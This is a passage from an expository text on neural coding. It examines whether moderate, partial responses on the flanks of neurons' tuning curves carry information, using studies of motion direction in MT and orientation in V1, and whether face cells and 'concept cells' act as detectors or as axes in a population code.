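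$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_i n_i \log f_i(\theta)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of spikes from cell $i$ and $f_i$ is its tuning curve. A layer of output units could calculate this sum in a single step, with one unit for each possible stimulus and connection strengths set by the logarithms of the tuning curves. The strongest output would then mark the most likely stimulus.

They applied the method to the middle temporal area (MT), where most cells are selective for the direction of motion. For cells with a standard bell-shaped curve around the circle of directions, the logarithm of the tuning curve is a cosine. To choose between directions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the reader multiplies the spikes of a cell that prefers $\theta_i$ by a weight proportional to

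$$\cos(\theta_1 - \theta_i) - \cos(\theta_2 - \theta_i) = 2\sin\left(\frac{\theta_1-\theta_2}{2}\right)\sin(\theta_i - m)$$

where $m$ is the direction midway between the two. The weight is always largest for cells that prefer directions 90 degrees from the midpoint. If the choice is between left and right, those cells prefer exactly left or right, so the cells that fire hardest also have the largest weights. If the two directions are only 12 degrees apart, the cells that fire hardest have weights close to zero, and the cells with the largest weights barely fire. The greatest contribution then comes from cells in between, which respond moderately.

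Reading the flanks therefore requires no special strategy, because the same rule uses peaks for coarse choices and flanks for fine ones.

### When the peak tells more

Fisher information is zero at the peak, but a response at the peak is still informative. It cannot reveal whether the bar has turned by a degree or two, yet 25 spikes in half a second make it very unlikely that the bar is horizontal if the cell prefers vertical. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, used a measure that covers both kinds of knowledge. They began with the specific information of a response $r$, which is the amount by which that response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus:

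$$i(r) = H(\Theta) - H(\Theta \mid r)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. They then averaged $i(r)$ over all the responses that a given stimulus can produce, to get the stimulus-specific information:

$$\mathrm{SSI}(\theta) = \sum_r p(r \mid \theta)\, i(r)$$

A stimulus scores highly if it tends to produce responses that few other stimuli could have produced.

In Butts and Goldman's model cell, which had a tuning width of 30 degrees, the most informative stimuli under low noise were 37 degrees either side of the peak, with a smaller local maximum at the peak itself. When they made the noise four times as large, the peak became the most informative. In heavy noise, an intermediate firing rate is ambiguous because it could be a strong response lowered by noise or a weak one raised by it. A very high rate is less ambiguous, since only stimuli near the peak are likely to produce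 it.

Butts and Goldman calculated that the average cell in one set of V1 recordings was noisy enough to be most informative at its peak. It produced 39 spikes there and had a baseline 16 per cent as high. A cell with three times the firing rate was most informative near its flanks, but only slightly more so than at its peak. The cell in the worked example produces only 25 spikes at its peak, so its counts are noisier than the average V1 cell's, although its zero baseline makes its weaker responses less ambiguous.

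Adding cells favours the flanks of the tuning curve over the peak, because averaging reduces independent noise. Butts and Goldman showed this with four wind-sensitive cricket neurons whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. At the noise level physiologists had measured, a single neuron was most informative about winds 67 degrees from its preferred direction. At three times that noise, a neuron considered alone was most informative at its peak. The information it added to what the other three conveyed was not greatest at the peak until the noise reached five times the measured level. A longer counting window also reduces the relative noise, so a cell's response may distinguish stimuli only coarsely in the first few milliseconds and more finely later.

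When the task is to choose between two known stimuli, the noise level no longer determines whether the peak or the flank is best. For two stimuli 6 degrees apart, Butts and Goldman found the flank best at every noise level they tried, and for two opposite directions they found the peak best. Experiments on fine discrimination are therefore the most favourable case for partial responses, because they pose the kind of problem that flanks are good for, whereas an animal looking for food among leaves faces a mixture of coarse and fine problems.

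### Noise that cells share

Noise shared by many cells limits what any reader can recover, however many cells it pools. A hundred independent cells, each as well placed as the one in the worked example, would give the orientation to within 0.47 degrees, ten times better than one cell. But if an earlier stage made the bar appear tilted by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, all hundred cells would respond as if the tilt were real. The total error would then be about 2.05 degrees, and adding a thousand more cells would hardly reduce it.

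Jazayeri and Movshon's decoder ignores correlations of this kind. They argued in 2006 that the brain could not easily correct for them, because the correlations change with the stimulus, which is not known in advance.

Learning can also change how much information cells share. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) recorded from V4 while two monkeys learned, over weeks, to distinguish horizontal from vertical patterns and one diagonal from the other. They calculated the Fisher information in the cells' real responses, then again after shuffling the trials to remove the correlations between cells. The difference measures redundancy, the information lost to shared noise. Redundancy was close to zero at the start of training and rose until each cell shared roughly half of its information with the other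 recorded cells.

The rise in redundancy did not make the population less informative, because the individual cells became more informative as they learned. Redundancy also rose more consistently during the task than when the monkeys viewed the same patterns passively. Liu and colleagues concluded that later areas were sending signals about expectations back to V4. If so, some of the information in a cell's partial response during a task comes from the animal's developing judgement, not directly from the stimulus.

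### Testing perception by adaptation

People can distinguish two lines whose orientations differ by 0.3 to 0.5 degrees, although cortical cells respond across a range of 10 to 25 degrees. The calculation above implies that about 135 independent cells, each as well placed as the one in the example, could together distinguish a difference of 0.4 degrees. It does not show that people use the flanks of the tuning curves to make such fine judgements.

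Jazayeri and Movshon cite a 1985 experiment by David Regan and K. I. Beverley as part of the evidence that people use the flanks of cells' tuning curves to judge orientation. Staring at a high-contrast grating temporarily reduces the responses of cells that prefer its orientation. If people judge orientation from the most active cells, this should impair their judgment most when the test grating is parallel to the one they stared at. If they use the flanks, it should impair their judgment most when the test grating is tilted some way from the first, because the weakened cells are then the ones whose activity changes most when the test grating turns slightly.

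Regan and Beverley found that adapting to a grating made people worse at discriminating between gratings tilted about 10 to 20 degrees from it, but barely affected their ability to detect them. For gratings parallel to the adapting one, detection got worse and discrimination improved. The 10 to 20 degree range fits the theory well. For example, a Poisson cell with a tuning width of 10 degrees would be most informative 14 degrees from its peak.

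Reducing the activity of cells that contribute almost nothing to a fine judgement should leave the judgement about the same. Since judgements of parallel gratings improve, adaptation must also change the other cells or how later stages compare their responses. *Adaptation shapes the representational geometry in mouse V1* reports a similar result in recordings of hundreds of cells at once. When gratings of one orientation appeared more often than others, responses near that orientation decreased, but the population distinguished nearby orientations better.

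Regan and Beverley also found that orientation discrimination varied by only about 10 per cent either way as contrast rose from 3 to 25 times the level needed for detection, and that people did not confuse a change of contrast with a change of orientation. Comparing cells' responses, as the ratio in the worked example does, would explain why people did not confuse the two. It would explain the nearly constant discrimination only if the cells' noise also stayed roughly steady over that range.

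### An illusion of motion

Flank reading might also distort what people see. In *A new perceptual illusion reveals mechanisms of sensory decoding* (2007), Jazayeri and Movshon showed six people a field of moving dots for one second. Between 3 and 12 per cent of the dots moved together, in a direction within 22 degrees of a boundary marked by a bar at the edge of the field. The rest moved randomly. The viewers reported whether the motion was clockwise or anticlockwise of the boundary. On about 30 per cent of trials, they then turned a line to show the direction they had seen. Each viewer completed roughly 8,000 trials.

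Participants' choices showed no systematic bias, but their estimates did. People who had correctly judged the motion to be clockwise set the line too far clockwise, and those who had correctly judged it to be counterclockwise set the line too far counterclockwise. The errors were largest when few dots moved together or the direction was close to the boundary.

Jazayeri and Movshon explained this as a side effect of relying on the flanks of the cells' tuning curves. To make the fine choice, viewers would give most weight to cells preferring directions some way to either side of the boundary. If they used the same weighting to estimate the direction, the estimate would shift away from the boundary, especially when the evidence was weak. For each viewer, a single weighting profile reproduced the estimates at every direction and dot strength.

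In a control experiment, two other people made a coarse judgement of whether the dots moved towards the bar or away from it. Their estimates were not shifted away from the bar and, if anything, shifted slightly towards it. The dots were much the same in both experiments, so the illusion depends on the task.

The illusion can also arise without flank reading. Stocker and Simoncelli (2008), in *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception*, proposed that people sometimes commit to one interpretation of a stimulus and make later judgements as if it were certain. Suppose the evidence centres on 5 degrees clockwise with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. Someone who has just answered "clockwise", and so rules out every anticlockwise direction, will arrive at an average of 14 degrees. With a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the average is only 6.4 degrees. This produces the same outward shift, which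 again grows when the evidence is weak, without giving any cell extra weight. The proposal also predicts no outward shift in the coarse task, because deciding that the dots are moving towards the bar rules out only directions that were already very unlikely.

Jazayeri and Movshon had considered whether people adjusted their estimates to agree with their choices. They replied that any such account would need to be about as complex as their own, and that theirs explained both responses with a single mechanism. That is a reasonable argument against an arbitrary response bias but a weaker one against Stocker and Simoncelli's model, which is also simple. The illusion is consistent with flank reading but gives little reason to prefer it.

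### Hidden motion

A second experiment, reported in *Integration of sensory evidence in motion discrimination* (Jazayeri and Movshon, 2007), tested the weighting more directly by adding motion too weak for people to notice. Viewers judged whether dots were moving left or right or, in a finer version, 10 degrees to the left or right of straight up. The added motion came from a small proportion of the dots, which moved in a different direction on some trials. Three people completed each version, with about 5,000 trials per person.

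The hidden motion biased people's choices without changing their overall accuracy. It had the greatest effect when its direction was close to left or right in the coarse task, and 30 to 60 degrees from straight up in the fine task. At those angles in the fine task, it swayed choices more than the same amount of motion in one of the two target directions would have, even though nobody was looking for motion at those angles.

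This is stronger evidence than the illusion because the experimenters changed the cells' activity, through the stimulus, and observed the effect on the choice. But it does not show which cells the choice depended on. Jazayeri and Movshon concluded that people gave most weight to cells preferring directions well to either side. A reader that used only two groups of cells, preferring 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right, could show the same pattern. If those cells have a tuning width of 40 degrees, hidden motion at 45 degrees to the right drives the right-preferring group at 68 per cent of its maximum and the left-preferring group at 39 per cent. Motion at 10 degrees to the right drives them at 100 and 88 per cent. The difference between the groups is about two and a half times as large at 45 degrees.

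Jazayeri and Movshon rejected this narrower reader for other reasons, including recordings from monkeys, but both readers use partial responses. One uses moderate responses to the target motion from cells that prefer other directions, and the other uses moderate responses to the hidden motion from cells that prefer the targets. Neither would produce this pattern if it ignored responses well below the peak.

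### Which cells go with the choice?

Recordings from monkeys can show which cells' activity is related to a fine judgement. In 2005, Purushothaman and Bradley recorded from direction-selective MT cells while monkeys judged small differences in motion direction. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions in a visual stereo-motion task* explains that the researchers kept the stimuli and task the same while testing cells with different preferred directions and sensitivities. The monkeys could distinguish directions only 1 to 2 degrees apart, and very few individual cells came close to that precision.

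Purushothaman and Bradley also measured each cell's choice probability, which is the chance of correctly telling the monkey's choice from that cell's response alone when the stimulus gave no clue. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was slightly but significantly above that, and more sensitive cells had higher choice probabilities. According to Jazayeri and Movshon, cells preferring directions quite far from the two alternatives influenced the monkeys' choices more than cells preferring the alternatives themselves. Purushothaman and Bradley concluded that the monkeys drew on a large and varied pool of cells. Matching the monkeys' performance required combining more than 20 cells.

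The results fit flank reading, but a choice probability does not prove that the brain uses the cell. In *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, deCharms and Zador (2000) imagine two MT cells that receive identical information, only one of which has an outgoing fibre. If each cell had its own noise, only the connected cell's random fluctuations would correlate with the animal's choices. If they shared all their noise, both cells would predict the choice equally well, and only interfering with them could reveal which one affected it. Real cells share some of their noise, so an unused cell can have a choice probability above 0.5 merely because its noise correlates with that of cells the brain does use.

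The decision can also change the cell's activity. In *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017) recorded from two brain areas while monkeys judged their own motion. Cells in both areas seemed to have similar tuning curves during the task. Separating the effects of stimulus and choice showed that the tuning came mainly from sensory input in one area and mainly from the choice in the other. In the second area, the cells' responses to the stimulus did not predict their choice signals.

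MT itself shows a similar separation. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* reports that cells' sensitivity to motion correlated strongly with their contribution to a readout of direction (0.65), but hardly at all with their contribution to a readout of the monkey's choice (0.04). Zhao, Yates and colleagues (2020) also found that stimulus and choice signals were misaligned, in *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT*. A cell's relation to the choice is therefore a poor measure of how heavily later stages weight it.

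Purushothaman and Bradley found that the most sensitive cells had the highest choice probabilities. Flank reading predicts this, but feedback could also produce it. In V4, Liu and colleagues found that redundancy rose more with learning among the cells most informative about the task, which suggests that feedback can act most strongly on the same cells that a good decoder would weight most.

### Practice and the slope of the curve

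If fine judgements depend on the flanks, practice might make the flanks steeper. Fisher information increases with the square of the slope, so a 20 per cent steeper slope gives 44 per cent more information if the firing rate stays the same.

Schoups, Vogels and colleagues (2001), in *Practising orientation identification improves orientation coding in V1 neurons*, trained monkeys to identify small differences around one orientation, then measured tuning curves in V1. The curves had become steeper at the trained orientation, but only in the cells best placed to encode it. Since a tuning curve has no slope at its peak, these cells must have preferred other orientations, with the trained orientation falling on the flanks of their curves. The curves did not steepen at orientations the monkeys had not practised.

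Cells changed much less in another training experiment. *Physiological correlates of perceptual learning in monkey V1 and V2* (2002) describes monkeys that practised distinguishing orientations for more than six months and became much better at it than untrained monkeys or people. Slightly fewer cells preferred orientations near the trained one, but otherwise the cells serving the trained part of the visual field were almost indistinguishable from those serving the opposite side. These changes were too small to explain the improvement. Judging from models, later stages may have learned to combine the same V1 signals more effectively.

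Both explanations are compatible with flank reading, because a steeper flank or better use of an existing one would help. They differ on whether V1 has to change, and the experiments do not settle that. Neither experiment shows that the monkeys used the information in the flanks, but the change that Schoups and colleagues found would be an odd coincidence if the flanks had no role in the task.

### Changing the cells directly

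Electrical stimulation of MT can change monkeys' judgements of motion, so activity in this area affects perception, but stimulation reveals less about how later stages use the cells' responses. In their paper on hidden motion, Jazayeri and Movshon describe the results as inconclusive. Stimulation during eye tracking suggested that the brain averages over the population, while stimulation during choices between directions suggested that it follows the most active group. The current might also create its own sensation of motion, which would make it a poor imitation of a slight change in a flank cell's firing rate.

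Newer methods use light to activate chosen cells individually. In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, experimenters measured the orientation tuning of V1 cells in awake mice, then activated groups that shared a preferred orientation while the mice saw no visual stimulus. The effect on other V1 cells' activity depended on their tuning and on the size of the activated group. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* describes a similar experiment that also recorded from surrounding areas. A program trained only on responses to real gratings could classify the activity that the artificial stimulation produced.

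These experiments show that activating V1 cells with a particular tuning can produce orientation-specific effects in other cells, which recordings alone could not establish. They do not test whether a mouse uses those effects to judge orientation. Activating cells that all prefer the same orientation also resembles showing them that orientation, whereas a fine judgement depends on slight changes in the firing rates of cells that prefer other orientations.

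## Are cells that prefer faces or particular people detectors?

Orientation is continuous, so a cell that prefers vertical bars is easy to think of as a filter. Faces and people seem more like categories, because a picture usually either shows a face or does not, so cells that prefer them are the best candidates for detectors. The extreme case is the "grandmother cell", an imagined cell that fires only when someone sees or thinks of one particular person.

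Face cells respond more to faces than to other objects. Many of them lie in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing low on the side of the brain. Edmund Rolls and his colleagues at the University of Oxford counted a monkey's cell as face-selective if its strongest response to a face was more than twice its strongest response to any other image. A cell can meet this criterion and still respond much more strongly to some faces than to others.

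### What the weaker responses carry

In *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, Rolls and Tovee (1995) tested 14 face cells in macaques with 23 faces and 45 other images, mostly natural scenes. One cell fired at 20 spikes per second before any image appeared. It fired much faster for two faces, somewhat faster for others, and below its resting rate for a few. On average, faces raised its rate by 27 spikes per second and the other images lowered it by 3.

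One bit of information is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and identifying one image out of 20 takes 4.32 bits. A cell's firing rate conveyed 0.39 bits on average about which of 20 faces the monkey was viewing, but only 0.07 bits about which of 20 other images it was viewing. The cells' responses therefore helped to tell faces apart, but for other images they indicated little more than the absence of a face.

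To describe how widely a cell's activity is spread across images, Rolls and Tovee used a measure called sparseness:

$$a = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2/n}$$

Here $r_i$ is the firing rate for image $i$ out of $n$ images. Sparseness is 1 if the cell fires equally for every image and $1/n$ if it fires for only one. The cells averaged 0.65, which suggests broad responses, but resting activity inflates this number. A cell that rests at 20 spikes per second and rises to 60 for one image in ten would have a sparseness of 0.8, even though it is an excellent detector. Subtracting its resting rate lowers the value to 0.1. When Rolls and Tovee subtracted the real cells' resting rates, the average fell to 0.33 across all the images but was still 0.60 across the faces alone. The figure for faces alone is the better evidence that face cells respond to faces by degrees.

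Rolls, Treves and colleagues (1997), in *Information in the Neuronal Representation of Individual Stimuli*, asked which responses carried the information. For each image $s$, they calculated

$$I(s) = \sum_r P(r \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{P(r \mid s)}{P(r)}$$

where $r$ is the cell's response. The result is large when an image produces firing rates that are unusual for that cell.

The average amount of information a cell conveys does not show whether it is a filter or a detector. A noiseless detector for one face in 20 would convey 4.32 bits when that face appeared and 0.07 bits when any other did, which averages 0.29 bits. The real cells averaged 0.36 bits but spread the information more evenly across faces. On average, a cell conveyed 1.8 bits about its most identifiable face, and it conveyed useful amounts about several others.

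A low firing rate could identify a face well. One cell fired briskly for 19 of 20 faces but at only 11 spikes per second for the last, and that low rate conveyed 3.1 bits about the face. In six of the 14 cells, the face that the response identified best produced a below-average rate. When the set also included scenes and objects, this was true of only three cells, because low rates had become common. How much a weak response conveys therefore depends on what else the animal might be looking at.

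Responses close to a cell's average rate conveyed almost nothing about which image had appeared. Rolls and colleagues explained this with a formula for the rate at which information arrives in the first instant of a response:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = r\log_2\frac{r}{\bar r} + (\bar r - r)\log_2 e$$

where $\bar r$ is the cell's average rate. If that average is 50 spikes per second, a rate of 100 gives 28 bits per second, a rate of 25 gives 11, and silence gives 72. A rate of 50 gives none, although Fisher information, which concerns small changes in a stimulus, can still be high there.

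Across all the images and cells, most of the information came from firing rates well below average, with the peak at about half the average. Low rates contributed so much partly because they were so common, so this does not mean that each weak response is especially informative. Many of the low rates were probably not partial responses. The cells averaged about 30 spikes per second across the images and 23 at rest, so half the average rate would often be below the resting rate.

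### Reading 14 cells at once

A later stage would receive input from many face cells, so Rolls, Treves and Tovee, in *The representational capacity of the distributed encoding of information*, tested how well simple operations could identify a face from all 14. They had ten trials for each of 20 faces. They set one trial aside, averaged the other nine to get a typical pattern of firing rates for each face, and compared the remaining trial with every pattern:

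$$\cos\phi_s = \frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{m}_s}{|\mathbf{r}|\,|\mathbf{m}_s|}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ lists the 14 rates on the test trial and $\mathbf{m}_s$ lists the average rates for face $s$. The reader selects the face with the highest value. A neuron could calculate the numerator by summing its weighted inputs, and inhibition could scale the result.

This simple reader identified 66 per cent of the faces correctly, compared with 67 per cent for a near-optimal statistical method and 5 per cent for guessing. It extracted 2.30 bits of information, 83 per cent of the 2.77 bits that the near-optimal method extracted. It fell further behind on information than on accuracy because it estimated the probabilities of the less likely faces crudely.

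With the near-optimal method, information rose almost in proportion to the number of cells, from 0.33 bits with one cell to 2.77 bits with 14. Each additional bit doubles the number of faces a reader can distinguish, so that number grows exponentially with the number of cells, whereas a population of grandmother cells needs at least one new cell for every new face.

A later stage would thus need no elaborate machinery to use the cells' graded responses. But the decoder also used the strong responses, and Rolls and colleagues did not test how accurate it would be if they rounded every firing rate to high or low. They also recorded the cells one at a time and combined the trials afterwards, which removes any noise that the cells share. In the paper on individual stimuli, Rolls and colleagues called it "a separate issue" whether later neurons can use responses below the average.

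### Category information outside the preferred regions

Brain imaging raised the same question about whole regions of the brain. Parts of the human ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, respond most to faces, and others respond most to places. In *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) asked whether the weaker responses in these regions also carry information about what a person is viewing.

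Six people viewed faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers divided each person's data in half and compared every pair of categories. For example, they checked whether the pattern of activity for chairs in one half resembled the pattern for chairs in the other half more than it resembled the pattern for shoes. The same-category patterns were more alike in 96 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent expected by chance.

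Haxby and colleagues then removed every location that responded most to either of the two categories in a comparison, and accuracy fell only to 94 per cent. Within the region that responded most to faces, patterns still identified categories with 83 per cent accuracy, although they did not reliably identify shoes. In a reanalysis of earlier data, the team matched responses to photographs with responses to line drawings. Accuracy was 96 per cent even without the locations that responded most, so the patterns did not depend on superficial properties of the photographs. Haxby and colleagues concluded that small responses are "an integral part" of how the cortex represents objects.

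The word "integral" is stronger than the evidence supports. Each measurement covers a few millimetres of cortex and a very large number of cells, so a weak response at one location could come from many cells firing moderately or a few firing strongly. A region made entirely of sharp detectors, mixed in different proportions from place to place, could produce the same patterns. The experiment shows that information about a category extends beyond the places that respond most to it, but it tells us little about the partial responses of single cells.

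Other researchers disputed how much information the selective regions contain. In 2002, Mona Spiridon and Nancy Kanwisher reported that regions selective for faces or places distinguished their preferred category from others much better than they distinguished two other categories from each other, which favours the view that these regions are specialised. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell then trained a single network on six categories of photographs from an earlier study and applied the same kinds of pattern analysis to its object-encoding layer. The network reproduced the results of both groups. If one model can produce both sets of results, neither set is strong evidence for the theory its discoverers favoured.

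Some people with brain damage lose the ability to recognise faces but can still recognise other objects. Haxby and colleagues also acknowledged that this selective loss is hard to explain if every part of this cortex helps to represent every category.

### A face cell as a measuring axis

Rolls's experiments established that face cells respond by degrees, but not what the degrees measure. In 2017, Chang and Tsao, in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, proposed a simple answer. They described each face as a list of numbers, some for its shape and some for its appearance once differences in shape had been removed. Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017) explains that the lists treat faces as points in a space of 50 dimensions. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the cell's response as

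$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c_0$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ describes the face, $\mathbf{c}$ gives the cell's preferred direction in the space, and $c_0$ is a constant.

Suppose a cell responds to only two features, eye spacing ($f_1$) and face width ($f_2$), each measured as a difference from the average face. Its rate is $20 + 6f_1 + 8f_2$ spikes per second. The average face produces 20 spikes per second, and a face one unit above average on both features produces 34. A face with eye spacing of 4 and width of −3 looks very different from the average face but also produces 20, because the two contributions cancel. Changing a face in that direction, at right angles to the cell's axis, doesn't affect the cell's firing.

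A detector for a particular face should respond less as a face departs from the preferred one in any direction. An axis cell's response instead keeps rising in one direction and is flat in most others, so its preferred stimulus is only the most extreme face that the experimenter showed. Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* describes a cell that responds to nose width and eye size but ignores the shape of the lips. One such cell cannot identify anybody, but a population with different axes can locate any face in the space, and Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces accurately from the cells' firing rates.

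In a commentary, Rossion and Taubert (2017) disputed the claim that *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* had "cracked the code" of face recognition. They noted that researchers had long reported graded responses and proposed population codes, and they called the alternative, one cell for each face, a straw man. They are right about the history, as Rolls's results show. But "population code" covers many possibilities, including cells that each respond most to one face and less to similar ones. Chang and Tsao did rule out this serious alternative, because a cell's response stayed flat when faces varied at right angles to its axis, which is evidence against such a code.

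### Responses to things that are not faces

In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) tested whether the axis applies only to faces, which would make weak responses to other objects accidental. They recorded in and around macaque face patches, where face cells are concentrated, and found that the cells gave graded responses to hundreds of other objects. From those responses alone, the researchers could predict how strongly a cell preferred faces. They also learned things about its tuning that they could not learn from its responses to faces. The features that best explained the responses came from networks trained to recognise objects in general. The researchers concluded that a face cell's response depends on how far an object lies along a direction in a space of all objects, and that faces lie far along it.

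A recording site might prefer faces because faces contain a particular arrangement of edges and colours, which other objects contain to a lesser extent. *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons* (Owaki, Vidal-Naquet and colleagues, 2018) provides some support for this. The study compared recordings from face-preferring sites in macaques with 560,000 fragments of natural images, and searched for the fragment whose similarity to the test images best matched each site's responses. The best fragments had an average correlation of 0.68 with responses to 104 images, and accounted for both the general preference for faces and the differences among faces. Each recording averaged many neighbouring cells, so individual cells could be more selective.

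Other experiments fit better with Barlow's proposal that a higher firing rate means greater certainty that a feature is present. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* describes face cells that responded to the part of a scene where a body implied a face should be, even if something else was there. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports that, in people, most sites selective for face-like objects were also selective for real faces. Their responses to face-like objects were weaker than to real faces but followed a similar pattern across sites and over time. Both findings make sense if a moderate response means there may be a face.

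But how face-like an object looks does not fully explain how strongly face cells respond to it. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* compared ten objects that contained an illusory face with ten that did not. People had rated how easily they could see a face in the objects, and both groups scored about 3 out of 10. Face cells still responded slightly more to the objects with illusory faces. If their firing rates reflected only how face-like an object looks, the two groups should have produced the same response.

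### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that a face cell can fit different descriptions at different moments. They recorded from two face patches in macaques that viewed more than a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects. They used features from AlexNet to calculate each cell's preferred axis separately from its responses to faces and to the other objects. If Vinken's group was right that a cell has a single axis, the two axes should match.

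Averaged over the whole response, the cells' axes for faces did not match their axes for other objects. The object axes all pointed roughly towards the part of the space where faces lie, so the more an object's features resembled those of faces, the more the cells fired. The face axes pointed in many directions. The researchers found the reason by calculating the axes in windows of 20 milliseconds. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's face axis matched its object axis. The code for faces then changed in less than 20 milliseconds. In the first of the two patches, the face axes of 62 per cent of the cells reversed along the main dimensions of the object space, so features that had raised the cells' firing now lowered it. The cells also became sensitive to finer details of faces. For other objects, the axis stayed the same.

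Strong firing did not cause the switch. Animal bodies without visible heads made the cells fire more than some faces did but left the axis unchanged, while some degraded faces triggered the switch despite producing weak responses. Shi and colleagues think connections within each patch cause the switch, partly because it happened later in the second patch than in the first, so feedback from the second patch is an unlikely cause.

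The early response suits detecting faces, since its firing rate roughly measures how likely an object is to be a face. The later response suits telling faces apart, since its rate is closer to measuring the face's features. Neither response is a detector in the strict sense, because the rate varies continuously along an axis in both periods.

The switch creates a problem for any downstream decoder that uses the partial responses, because a rate of 30 spikes per second can mean opposite things at 90 and 130 milliseconds. A program that Shi and colleagues trained to reconstruct faces from early responses failed completely on late ones. A decoder would have to use different weights at different times, or use only one of the two periods. Familiarity may complicate decoding further, since they cite an earlier report that familiar faces change the axes at long delays.

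### Does the brain use responses to non-preferred objects?

If moderate activity in a face region helps people perceive other objects, disturbing the region should affect how they see those objects. Experimenters have done this in three ways, and the results partly favour the detector description.

Pitcher, Charles and colleagues (2009), in *Triple dissociation of faces, bodies, and objects in extrastriate cortex*, held a magnetic coil over people's heads to briefly disrupt small areas of cortex. Disrupting an area that prefers faces made people worse at telling apart faces, but not bodies or objects. Disrupting an area that prefers bodies made them worse only with bodies, and disrupting one that prefers objects made them worse only with objects. All three areas respond to some extent to all three kinds of image, so the simplest interpretation is that the weaker responses don't help people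 tell images apart.

The result is less decisive about weak responses than about strong ones because other areas may carry similar information, as with the hidden units in Lehky and Sejnowski's network. Losing a face area's small contribution to perceiving a chair might therefore have no measurable effect. Still, the experiment limits how important that contribution can be for the tasks Pitcher and colleagues used.

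Electrical stimulation makes a stronger case for detectors. In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) stimulated face-preferring sites in a man who had electrodes on the surface of his brain for medical reasons. He reported seeing parts of faces on whatever he was looking at, including a box and a ball. He did not report that the object itself had changed into a slightly different box or ball. Later stages of his brain apparently treated extra activity at these sites as evidence of a face, whatever he was looking at.

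This is what we would expect if downstream areas treated these cells as detectors. But the evidence comes from one patient, and a current that drives many cells together resembles a strong response more than a weak one, so the result shows how the brain interprets high activity at these sites. Downstream areas could interpret high activity as a face and still use moderate activity to judge the shape of a ball.

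*The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* (Moeller, Crapse and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing that possibility. Monkeys judged whether two successive images were the same while the experimenters stimulated a face patch. Stimulation strongly distorted perception of faces, and the effect depended on hitting the centre of the patch. It did not alter perception of many other objects, but it did for some, such as apples, whose shape is compatible with a face, and cartoon houses, which look a little like one. Shi and colleagues omit these exceptions when they describe face-patch stimulation as distorting faces but not other objects.

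The exceptions are the best evidence here that activity in face patches can influence how a monkey sees something other than a face. They do not prove that the patch's normal response to an apple contributes to seeing the apple, because artificially stimulating the patch also changed the perception of some objects that did not activate it at all.

Damage to one part of a general code for objects can cause a selective impairment even if there is no separate face module, which answers the difficulty that Haxby and colleagues had raised. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category selectivity*, studied networks that learned from photographs without category labels. The networks learned to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. Some units came to prefer faces,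 bodies, scenes or words, and silencing each group impaired recognition in a different way. Activity in the same units also predicted responses in the corresponding regions of the human brain.

Prince and colleagues predicted activity at each brain location from only a few units, with weights that could be positive or zero. Such a prediction depends mostly on the units that respond strongly to an image. Weak responses still contribute, but less than they would in Haxby's comparison of whole patterns.

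### Cells for particular people

The strongest case for detectors comes from the human medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and is important for memory. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes there to find the source of a patient's epileptic seizures, which lets researchers record from single cells while the patient looks at pictures.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from 993 units (single cells, or small groups that the electrode could not separate) in the medial temporal lobes of eight patients. Of the units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to varied pictures of the same person, place or thing. One fired to many photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to photographs of other people. Another responded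 to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. *Simple and complex cells revisited* contrasts these "concept cells" with the axis cells of the inferior temporal cortex, and suggests that the brain converts measurements of a face into more abstract memories as signals pass from the inferior temporal cortex to the medial temporal lobe.

A written name shares no visual features with a photograph, so an axis through face space could not explain why a cell responds to both. The same cells barely responded to most other pictures. We would expect both findings if the brain contained detectors for familiar people.

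Yet the discoverers denied that these were grandmother cells, and a calculation shows why. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and a session tests 100 of them at random. A cell that responded to only one of the 10,000 would respond in one session in a hundred. In the 2005 study, about 13 per cent of the units responded to something. Random testing would produce that rate if each cell responded to about 14 of the 10,000. The real number could be lower, because the experimenters chose many pictures that they expected the patient to know well, or higher, because they had time to show only a limited set. Quian Quiroga and colleagues set out their view in 2008 in *Sparse but not "grandmother-cell" coding in the medial temporal lobe*.

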